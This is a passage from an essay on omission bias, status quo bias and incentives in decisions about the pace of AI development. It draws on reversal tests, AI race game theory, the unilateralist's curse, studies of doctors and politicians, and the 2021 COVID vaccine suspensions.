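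One reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is a fair description of budgets, but voters could still consider extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

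Another reply is that the calculation treats a death from disease during a delay the same as a death caused by AI. Quinn's view implies that the developer would need a much stronger justification for the death caused by AI. This reply is more useful against a company that wants to launch than against one that merely declines to. It gives less support to a government ban, which may itself count as doing harm on McMahan's account.

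The reply is also weaker when the same people face the danger and receive the benefit. The healthy person in Kamm's road gains nothing from being run over, whereas a heart patient may gain from a dangerous operation. If a launch improved each person's chances of survival, it would be harder to say that the developer was sacrificing some people for others. But Bostrom accepts that the best time to launch differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less to lose than a healthy 20-year-old, who could wait for a safer launch.

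The surgery comparison also assumes that someone can consent. A patient chooses an operation for their own body, while a launch would affect everyone at once. Bostrom says his analysis of the trade-offs is meant to inform a decision, and he leaves open who should make it. A voter might support a launch because of his numbers, but they don't entitle a company to decide for everyone.

### Reversal tests for the pace of AI

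None of these reasons explains why the present pace of AI development would be the best one. Bostrom and Ord designed the *reversal test* for beliefs that the present level of something is best. Under this test, someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad should consider whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.

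A quantity can usually take many values, and few of them are better than all their neighbours, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few. If people who favour the present value can't explain why it would be, that is some reason to suspect status quo bias, though not proof of it.

Someone who opposes changing the pace of AI development in one direction should therefore say whether changing it in the other direction would be good. The challenge is for people who reject both changes. A campaigner for a pause who wants slower development passes easily, as does an enthusiast who wants faster development. Either may be badly wrong, but neither favours the present pace just because it is the present pace.

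Bostrom and Ord describe several good reasons for keeping a quantity at its current level. Changing it might be too expensive, as it might be for America to switch to metric units. The possible losses from a change might outweigh the possible gains. Some process might have already adjusted the quantity to a good level, as evolution probably did with the size of the human heart. Nobody has shown that a comparable process keeps the pace of AI development safe.

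The *double reversal test* makes some of these answers harder to defend. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison in the water supply will cause mild brain damage, and that people take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence enough to offset it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. If ending up cleverer is good in this case, then using the treatment should also be good where there was never any poison.

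A similar test for slowing AI could begin with a new chip design that is about to double the pace of development. Someone might support limits on training runs that would keep the pace where it is. If a materials shortage then made the new chips unavailable, the same limits would hold development below its original pace. If the person would still keep the limits, they have reason to support slower development today, even without the new chips.

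For speeding AI up, suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories, and someone supports subsidies to restore the original pace of development. Once the factories reopen, the subsidies would make development faster than it was before the earthquake. If the person would keep them anyway, they have reason to support faster development now. Someone who would remove both the limits and the subsidies is consistent, but must still explain why the original pace is better.

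These tests work less well for AI than for the poisoned water. By the time the factories reopen, researchers might know much more about the danger, so a person could reasonably change their mind. A fair version has to keep the evidence and the models' abilities the same. Bostrom and Ord say that the simple test is less conclusive for large changes. A person could consistently oppose both a total halt and a tenfold acceleration, because the best pace could easily lie between them. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed one way of answering it.

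It is also hard to decide what would stay the same during a pause. The essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that freezing a technology also freezes society. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more coal burning because demand for energy kept growing. If AI research stopped today, companies would still find new uses for existing models, and some jobs would still disappear. A pause therefore would not preserve the world as it is, and any case for one has to account for the risks of continuing without better AI.

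The tests also cover only consequences. Someone who opposes a launch because the public hasn't consented could fail both tests and still have a good objection, as long as they don't present it as a prediction.

A good answer to the reversal test gives specific reasons against a change in each direction. Suppose a company releases a model every ten weeks and its safety tests take eight. It might say that releasing one every six weeks would mean skipping tests, while releasing one every twenty would let a less careful rival take the lead. Outsiders could check both claims. The company should also be willing to change its pace if the facts change, for example by speeding up if its tests take only four weeks or slowing down if the rival adopts equally good tests.

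## How incentives and competition can look like bias

People with neither omission bias nor action bias can still act too often or too seldom, which can look like bias from outside. An official may face more blame for one kind of mistake than for another, a company may have rivals who won't wait, and a group may include one person whose bad judgement is enough to commit everyone.

### Uneven blame and credit

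A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying or rejecting a good one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website critical of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that officials worry much less about delays because they seldom get into trouble for them. Delays that affected AIDS patients were an exception, because those patients were organised and vocal. Econlib's *Asymmetric Accountability* gives the usual reason for the difference, that journalists can identify the patients harmed by an unsafe treatment, while nobody in particular seems responsible for the harm from a delay.

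Suppose a new drug would save 100 lives a year and its side effects would kill 10 people. An official who cared only about lives would approve it. But if each death from side effects brings the official 20 times as much criticism as each death for lack of the drug, approval would bring 200 units of criticism and refusal only 100. An official who wants to avoid criticism would therefore refuse it, even knowing exactly what the drug does.

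Econlib describes this behaviour as rational self-protection. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA also has a real bias, because it gives far too much weight to errors of commission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a biased official and one who fears blame would both refuse the drug.

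Counting a regulator's mistakes doesn't show whether it is biased, because the mistakes also depend on what companies submit. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* models a company that knows more about its drug than the regulator does and can run tests before submitting it. When testing is short, the bad drugs that win approval tend to come from large companies, which can test more cheaply, and the good drugs that get rejected tend to come from small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses, even if the officials' attitude to risk stays the same.

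People judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful actions, so the uneven blame officials face may come from the public's omission bias rather than the officials' own. An official who wants public approval will behave as if biased, and teaching that official to weigh risks correctly would not change the behavior.

Fear of blame could also have opposite effects on drugs and AI, making the same official slow to allow one and slow to restrict the other. A drug can't go on sale until an official approves it, so a cautious official keeps it off the market. Where a company can release an AI model without permission, an official has to step in to stop it, and may then take the blame for the lost benefits.

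Voters can also give credit unevenly. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how US voters respond to federal spending on relief after disasters and on preparedness for them, such as flood defences. They combined results from nearly all of the 3,141 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of spending and disaster damage in the three years before each election. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

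Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although it was much better value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. Sampling error in the main estimate alone would allow a total anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The $15 is also an average for past projects, so the next project might do less good.

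Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. For the 2000 election cycle, Healy and Malhotra calculated that an extra $1 per person for preparedness would have cost $291 million and left the public about $4 billion better off. Politicians also seem to have spent relief money with votes in mind. A county received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

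This isn't evidence that voters prefer action to inaction, because building a flood wall is as much an action as sending a cheque. Voters may simply have liked receiving money, since they rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra couldn't make a useful version of this comparison for preparedness spending, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals. They did find evidence against some other explanations. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, so voters weren't just forgetting the earlier money. Large preparedness projects also won no more votes than small ones.

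A big enough disaster can make prevention popular for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians voted for $4.1 billion of flood control in their own state. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as the top concern, though the two surveys may have used slightly different questions.

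If voters respond to AI accidents the same way, they will give little credit to a government that pays for safety testing beforehand and a lot to one that compensates the victims afterwards. A politician who wanted only votes would then do too little before an accident and might do too much after it. This would look like omission bias turning into action bias, and norm theory predicts the same pattern from regret alone. But the disaster study is weak evidence about new restrictions on AI after an accident, because restrictions don't give people money as compensation does.

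### When rivals won't wait

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race to build a very powerful AI or hold back. The winner of the race gets 10 points and the loser gets −10, unless the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, in which case both get −90. If both hold back, both get 0. A company that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. These rules follow a model in the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, but the numbers are invented for this example.

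If the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, a company that races alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −14, B: 5 |
| **A races** | A: 5, B: −14 | A: −4.5, B: −4.5 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −4.5 by racing and −14 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with −4.5, although they would each get 0 if both held back. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, neither company can improve its own result by holding back alone, but someone who saw only the outcome might diagnose action bias because both raced when holding back together would have served them better.

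Now suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and everything else stays the same:

| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −26, B: −10 |
| **A races** | A: −10, B: −26 | A: −18, B: −18 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, because 0 is better than −10. Joint restraint has become stable, meaning that neither company gains by breaking it. But if B races, A still does better by racing, so a race is also stable. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

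A's choice then depends on how much it trusts B. Holding back leaves A 10 points better off than racing if B also holds back, and 8 points worse off if B races. A should therefore hold back if it thinks B is at least 8/18, or about 44%, likely to hold back. If losing the race were twice as bad, A would need to be about 55% confident. Outside inspectors could give A this confidence without changing anyone's character or goals.

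In this model, the game changes from one type to the other when the chance of a catastrophe passes *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. Here that threshold is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. It would be 50% if a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good. Commenters on the essay discussed whether *W* might be larger than the essay assumes, since a leader might hope that powerful AI would save them from dying of old age.

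Once B is racing, though, the danger doesn't affect A's choice. A's payoffs of −18 and −26 both include 18 points of expected loss from a catastrophe, which A can't avoid by holding back. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses a different model of competing developers and concludes that a race stops only if developers have to bear the losses from ruin themselves, for example through legal liability.

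Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, are more hopeful about restraint. They model two countries that can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins, or pause for long enough to make it completely safe. A country should pause, provided its rival also pauses, if:

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

It should pause even if its rival races if:

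*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) / (1 − *s*) − 1

The symbols mean:

- *C*: the cost of losing control of the AI, where a safe win is worth 1
- *W*: the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- *P*: the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice
- *s*: the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85
- *B*: the advantage from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology

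For two equally capable countries with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the limits are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A country might pause alone because it would still have about an 18% chance of beating an equally capable rival that races, and its win would be safe. Restraint is easier when the rivals have less at stake between them. If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

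A clear lead can make the countries choose differently. Suppose one would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country races to catch up. They have the same goals and information, and choose differently only because their chances of winning differ, not because one is too timid or the other too eager.

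The model favours pausing because it assumes that a pause removes all the danger. If a pause removed only half, it would be much less attractive. Roussel and colleagues also expect restraint to be harder with more than two countries. They point to polls, open letters and international summits since 2023 as signs that people increasingly fear losing control. These are reasonable evidence of worry, but they don't show that any government puts the cost above 1.6. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that the major powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

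Some models assume that someone will build the technology. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses only whether to speed up by paying less attention to risk. The countries are likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

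The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total is spread over more companies, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of companies, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but they keep racing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

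This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while building the technology as fast as they can. It could also explain why a company might sincerely ask for regulation, since a rule that slows every company relieves the pressure to cut corners. Even without such a rule, a company can sometimes slow its rivals by convincing them that it is committed to being more careful.

Everyone in these models calculates correctly and can still end up in a dangerous race, so such a race is not in itself evidence of action bias. The models also don't show that real companies race for these reasons. Bias could still affect how people estimate the payoffs, and they would then respond rationally to the wrong estimates.

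### When one person's judgement is enough

A group can act too often even if its members don't compete and want only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

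This is the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model whose files they could publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking this is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 companies it would be about 88%.

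None of these companies needs to be biased. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, people are as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it, and their errors cancel out on average. But the most optimistic person decides whether the project goes ahead, and the larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated its value.

The 41% depends on the companies' mistakes being independent. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance would be only 10%. Real companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so the true figure is probably in between. Competition could raise it, because once one company has published, the others may see less reason to hold back.

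A veto produces the opposite error. Suppose the five companies are considering a worthwhile shared safety project that needs all five to agree. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest misjudgement of what is best for everyone.

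The table compares three rules for the five companies, assuming that each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project is blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one company can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one company can veto | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The same five companies look reckless under one rule and timid under another. A majority vote does much better than either extreme, but companies must accept being outvoted. If they can't hold a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, people's errors are typically as large as the real differences between projects. If four people can each act alone, each should do so only if a project seems better than about 84% of projects really are.

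Which rule applies to AI depends on the decision. Any one company can publish dangerous model files or spoil a pause that works only if every company joins. In both cases, the company that most underestimates the danger gets its way. Inside a company, the problem may be reversed. If the legal, safety and policy teams can each block a release, the most worried team decides, and good releases may take too long.

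The historical record doesn't clearly show that people should act alone less often. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that past experience doesn't clearly support their advice. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse sometimes pushed them closer to the right amount of it. Neither reply establishes that acting alone has usually been harmful. The arithmetic behind the curse is sound, but a group that is already too cautious might benefit from a few people who ignore the majority.

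### Observations that would separate bias from incentives

The obvious test for omission bias is to reverse only the default, but this may also change which choice attracts blame. Directors may be blamed more for approving a training run than for failing to veto one, because only approval is a visible act. A director who fears blame could therefore decline to approve a run, yet also decline to veto it if it were the default, without being biased. To rule this out, researchers could ask for the decision in secret, or the company could hold directors equally responsible for approving a run and for failing to stop it. If the default still changed the decision, fear of blame would be a poor explanation.

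Bias and fear of blame can also both contribute to the same choice. In the money game described earlier, some takers let the time run out even when nobody could punish them, and more did so when somebody could. The increase is evidence of an incentive, while the choices made without any threat could reflect bias, confusion or slow reactions. An experiment on AI decisions would likewise need to measure how much an incentive changes people's choices, not just whether it changes them.

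Varying what rivals do can help show whether competition explains a company's decision to race. Under both payoff tables above, a company that races only because others are racing should accept a halt that binds every company and that inspectors can check. A company that refuses the halt either thinks the race is worth the risk or doesn't trust the inspectors. The offer has to be real, because a company can gain goodwill by supporting an agreement it never expects to take effect.

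The same offer can test for omission bias if its default varies. In one version the halt begins unless a company objects, and in the other it begins only if the company signs. The terms, inspectors and publicity should be identical. A director who lets the halt begin in the first version but won't sign in the second is responding to the default, since rivals behave the same way in both.

Politicians who can't stand again have less to gain from popular spending. If they neglected preparedness as much as politicians seeking re-election, the desire for votes would be a weaker explanation for that neglect, though party loyalty might still influence them.

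To detect the unilateralist's curse, researchers would need risk estimates from everyone who could have acted, including those who didn't, recorded before anyone decided. Suppose five companies each estimate the risk of many releases. If their average estimates turn out about right, but the company that goes ahead is usually the one with the lowest estimate, the problem is that any one company can go ahead on its own judgement. If all five usually underestimate the risk, they share a bias or a source of bad information, and a vote wouldn't help.

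## Evidence from doctors, politicians and regulators

Most of the evidence on omission bias comes from students and online volunteers who imagined being in charge. Doctors, politicians and regulators make such decisions in their jobs, and their training, colleagues and reputations might change how they choose. The few experiments on professionals are also mostly questionnaires, and many are small, but they provide no evidence that experience eliminates the bias.

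### Doctors and the tests they didn't cancel

The best-known experiment on doctors is *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005), by Aberegg, Haponik and Terry. They mailed a questionnaire to 500 randomly chosen members of the American College of Chest Physicians, and 125 replied. The questionnaire described three patients. Each doctor received one of two versions, which differed in what was already being done for the patient.

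One patient had a low probability of a blood clot in the lung, and the doctors could send the patient home or do more tests. The researchers considered more tests the worse choice. When someone had already ordered the tests, 71% of the doctors let them go ahead instead of canceling them. When nobody had ordered them, 53% chose to test.

Another patient was in shock, and the doctors had to decide whether to insert a catheter into a large vein as well as giving drugs to raise the blood pressure. In an earlier summary of the results, Aberegg and Terry (2004), in *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists*, report that 71% did without the catheter if a drug was already running and they could leave things as they were, compared with 50% otherwise. (The 2005 article gives the percentages as 50% and 29%, which is the same gap.)

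The third case concerned tube feeding, which a hypothetical trial had found to be harmful. The two versions differed in whether the feeding had already begun, but both offered a choice between acting and not acting. About half the doctors chose to feed the patient in each version. Aberegg and Terry concluded that the effect of the status quo disappears once the difference between action and omission is held constant, which agrees with Ritov and Baron's experiment on insurance policies. But so few doctors took part that a status quo effect of 10 percentage points could easily have gone undetected in the third case.

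The other two results are also imprecise. The 18-point gap in the first case is compatible with a true gap of about 1 to 35 points. Three-quarters of the doctors never replied, and those who did may not be typical. A doctor might also have taken the existing order for tests as a sign that a colleague had noticed something worrying, in which case leaving the order in place could be reasonable.

There is even less evidence from actual emergencies. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency care outside hospitals, found only three articles that reported omission bias. One is a case report on a 15-year-old boy with a blood clot, whose doctors thought in hindsight that they had worried too much about the bleeding that treatment might cause and too little about the clot. Doctors who know how a case ended can easily find a bias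 in it, so this report is more an illustration of omission bias than a test for it.

Questionnaire answers are probably a better guide to behavior when doctors answer about their own work than when people imagine an unfamiliar job. The study protocol *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?* notes that doctors' answers about written cases generally match what they do with simulated patients, but it is less clear how well those answers match their treatment of real patients.

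### Why doctors overtreat

Doctors are usually criticized for doing too much. *Overtreatment in the United States* (Lyu et al., 2017) reports a survey of 2,106 American physicians, whose median estimate was that about 21% of medical care was unnecessary. About 85% of them named fear of malpractice lawsuits as a reason, and 71% thought doctors were more likely to perform unnecessary procedures when they profited from them. These are opinions, and physicians may overstate the role of lawsuits because it is easier than faulting their own judgement.

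Stronger evidence on lawsuits comes from the US military. Service members treated in military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice, but family members treated there can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits does lead to extra treatment, then, but probably much less than doctors believe.

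Payment also affects how much care doctors provide. In *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) studied a change in how Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, set its fees in different regions. They estimated that a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care.

Doctors also overtreat hypothetical patients, even though nobody pays or sues them for those decisions. In *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* (Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues, 2021), 125 Brazilian intensive-care doctors completed six written cases. Eight experienced doctors had judged beforehand which patients belonged in intensive care. The participants' mistakes were almost all toward more treatment. Almost all of them admitted the suitable patients, but 42% also admitted an unsuitable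 one. When a case described two unsuitable patients, 59% admitted at least one.

In the case with one unsuitable patient, the odds of admission were about 2.5 times as high with three beds free as with only one. This may be less irrational than it looks, because the eight experts had assumed beds were scarce when they judged the patients. A patient who shouldn't get the last bed might still reasonably get one of three.

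So incentives explain some overtreatment, and the rest might come from habit, compassion, caution or action bias. The Brazilian doctors may have carried over habits they formed in hospitals where lawsuits and fees do matter. Overtreatment can also come from inaction, as in the lung-clot case, where the doctors did too much testing because they didn't cancel it. In a hospital where tests continue until someone stops them, doctors could appear to have an action bias when the problem is that they leave existing orders alone.

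The same uncertainty applies to an AI company that trains one large model after another. To distinguish eagerness to build from reluctance to cancel, researchers would have to change the default, as Aberegg and colleagues did.

Ramos and colleagues also tried this, with a case about the last free bed. In one version, doctors chose between giving the bed to an urgent patient and reserving it for someone awaiting planned surgery. In the other, the bed was already reserved, and doctors could cancel the reservation to admit one of two urgent patients. Omission bias predicts more mistakes in the second version, but doctors made far more in the first. This is only weak evidence against omission bias, because the second version also added another urgent patient, which gave doctors more reason to cancel.

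### Politicians and public officials

The strongest evidence on people in power comes from Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. They gave the same decision problems to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In the status quo problem, 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens chose between two economic plans, one that would bring 3% growth with a 3% deficit and another that would bring 5% growth with a 5% deficit. They randomly varied which plan they described as the status quo.

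On average, 67% of politicians and 64% of citizens chose whichever plan was the status quo, according to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*. The effect is easier to see in the share who chose the 3% plan:

| | When the 3% plan was the status quo | When the 5% plan was the status quo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | 69% | 34% | 35 points |
| Citizens | 68% | 40% | 28 points |

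A label that carried no information about the merits of either plan changed the choice of about a third of the politicians. Both groups showed a larger effect than the one Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated from students.

Sheffer and colleagues write that politicians are "as or more subject to" such errors than other people. For status quo bias, the evidence supports "as" better than "more", because chance could easily produce the 7-point difference between politicians and citizens. Politicians are older and more often male than the public, but comparing them with citizens of similar age and sex made little difference. Their views on government intervention in the economy did not explain the result either.

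However, the experiment measured status quo bias rather than omission bias. Everyone had to choose a plan, so keeping the existing one took as much effort as replacing it. Some politicians may also have reasoned that changing a national economic plan is expensive and disruptive, which would make their preference for the existing one partly sensible.

Another problem in the same study concerned a government loan programme for small businesses that would end without a vote to extend it. The government had put in $500 million, and the programme had so far returned either $450 million or $300 million. Officials wanted another $100 million for the extension. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted for it, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens.

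The researchers interpret this as a tendency to put more money into a failing project, and the politicians' higher figure is unlikely to be due to chance. But the officials also forecast that the extension would return the new $100 million and recover the whole shortfall. Anyone who believed them had good reason to vote yes, whatever had happened to the earlier money. Politicians may have been more supportive because they trust officials' forecasts more than the public does. Support was also slightly lower when the shortfall was larger, the opposite of what one would expect if people were trying to recover money already spent.

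The result does show that politicians readily voted to intervene. If they had generally preferred inaction, they would have let the programme end. A politician asked to renew an AI safety institute's budget may likewise be quite willing to act, especially if the institute's staff predict success.

Other research has produced mixed findings on whether politicians differ from the public. *In a league of their own*, a chapter comparing Dutch local politicians with students, describes some studies that found no gap between elites and the public, others that found mostly differences, and others with results in between.

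Civil servants seem to be affected too. Belardinelli tested several biases, including status quo bias, in a thesis based on ten randomised experiments with 600 Italian public workers. The workers were more likely to keep an inferior existing arrangement when they had a larger number of better alternatives. If this carries over to AI, a regulator with ten reasonable proposals for overseeing frontier companies might be slower to adopt any of them than a regulator with two.

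The public may push officials the other way, towards acting. The Living Library's *Responding to problems* describes two experiments in which 2,007 Danish citizens judged policymakers facing a problem. Participants rated policymakers who acted more favourably than those who didn't, whether things turned out well or badly. This contradicts the usual finding that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction, probably because the policymakers already had a problem to deal with and people expected them to respond, as with the losing football coach.

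### The vaccine suspensions of spring 2021

In March and April 2021, governments had to decide whether to keep giving COVID-19 vaccines that might, very rarely, cause fatal blood clots. This was a real version of Baron and Ritov's flu vaccine question, except that officials didn't know the death rates.

Germany suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 15 March. The country's vaccine regulator knew of seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among about 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. Three of the seven patients had died. France, Italy and Spain announced suspensions the same day. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and Germany resumed using it the next day.

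The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April, after six cases among more than 6.8 million doses. It lifted the pause ten days later. By then officials had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million doses, including three deaths. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50.

| | Germany, AstraZeneca | United States, Johnson & Johnson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clotting cases known at the start | 7 | 6 |
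| Doses given by then | About 1.6 million | About 6.8 million |
| Cases per million doses | About 4.4 | About 0.9 |
| Length of suspension | 4 days | 10 days |

The best argument for the pauses is that they provided information. The clots needed unusual treatment, because heparin, a common drug for clots, could make them worse. US officials used the pause to warn doctors about this and to look for more cases, and the number of known cases more than doubled. The pause also caused fairly little disruption, since Johnson & Johnson had supplied less than 5% of the country's doses and most people could get a different vaccine.

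Information about the AstraZeneca vaccine was valuable because whether to use it depended on age. Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre compared the vaccine's benefits and harms over 16 weeks at a low level of infection. For every 100,000 people in their twenties, the vaccine would prevent about 0.8 admissions to intensive care and cause about 1.1 serious clots. For people in their sixties, the figures were 14.1 and 0.2. At three times that level of infection, the vaccine was the safer choice even for people in their twenties. At the end of March, Germany restricted the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over.

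If the same people get the same vaccine after a pause, the pause prevents no clots, though doctors may have learned to treat them better by then. Meanwhile, people waiting for the vaccine can catch the disease. This risk and the damage to public confidence are the main arguments that the European suspensions were harmful. In YouGov polls, the share of people who considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe rose between February and March from 40% to 55% in Germany and from 43% to 61% in France. In Britain, which kept using the vaccine, 77% still considered it safe. But news of the clots would have worried people even without a suspension, so the polls don't show how much of the damage the pauses caused.

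Britain learned enough to adopt an age-based policy, much as Germany had, without suspending the vaccine first. By the end of March its regulator had found 79 cases and 19 deaths among about 20 million doses. In April it advised that people under 30 should be offered a different vaccine where possible.

Whether the suspensions showed omission bias depends on whether the bias is a reluctance to act or a reluctance to cause harm directly. Suspending a vaccine is an intervention, so an official who disliked acting would have let the programme continue. An official who disliked causing harm directly would have stopped it, because the state was giving people the vaccine but not the virus. The suspensions are therefore easier to explain by a reluctance to cause direct harm, which is also the better-supported part of omission bias.

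But officials had other reasons to suspend. They might have expected more blame for clots than for infections, or feared that continuing would look reckless once their neighbours had stopped. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, called his country's suspension a political choice and pointed to the decisions of Germany and France. Officials also disagreed in good faith about how much a few days of investigation were worth. Nobody can rerun the decision with a different default, so we can't use this case to separate these explanations.

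For AI, the episode is a useful example of a short pause with a clear question, a quick review and an expected date for an answer. Such a pause would be harder to repeat with a frontier model, because nobody has a count of near-catastrophes per training run comparable to the counts of clots and doses that regulators had.

### Expertise, accountability and group discussion

Companies often answer worries about bias by pointing to their experts, their oversight or their committees. None of these reliably removes it.

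Some kinds of experience do seem to reduce related errors. Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?* describes research on *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. Australian military officers showed less of it than students, and Israeli students with combat experience showed the least. But the groups differed in nationality and much else besides experience. A board with less outcome bias would be fairer to a director whose sensible halt turned out badly, so directors might be less afraid to order one.

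Experience can also create habits. Feldman and colleagues describe *inaction inertia*, in which people who pass up a good opportunity become less likely to take a slightly worse one later. In *action inertia*, people who agree to something small become more likely to agree to something bigger. A company that declined to pause when it had a comfortable lead might find it harder to pause after the lead shrinks, even if pausing is still worthwhile. A company that has often halted small runs might find it easier to halt a large one.

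Accountability had little effect on the politicians. When the question about economic plans stressed their public accountability, the share who kept the status quo fell from 70% to 65%, a change that could easily be chance. In the loan problem, the accountable version was set a month before an election, with reporters asking how the politician would vote. Support for the extension fell from 86% to 81%, also too small a change to be sure about.

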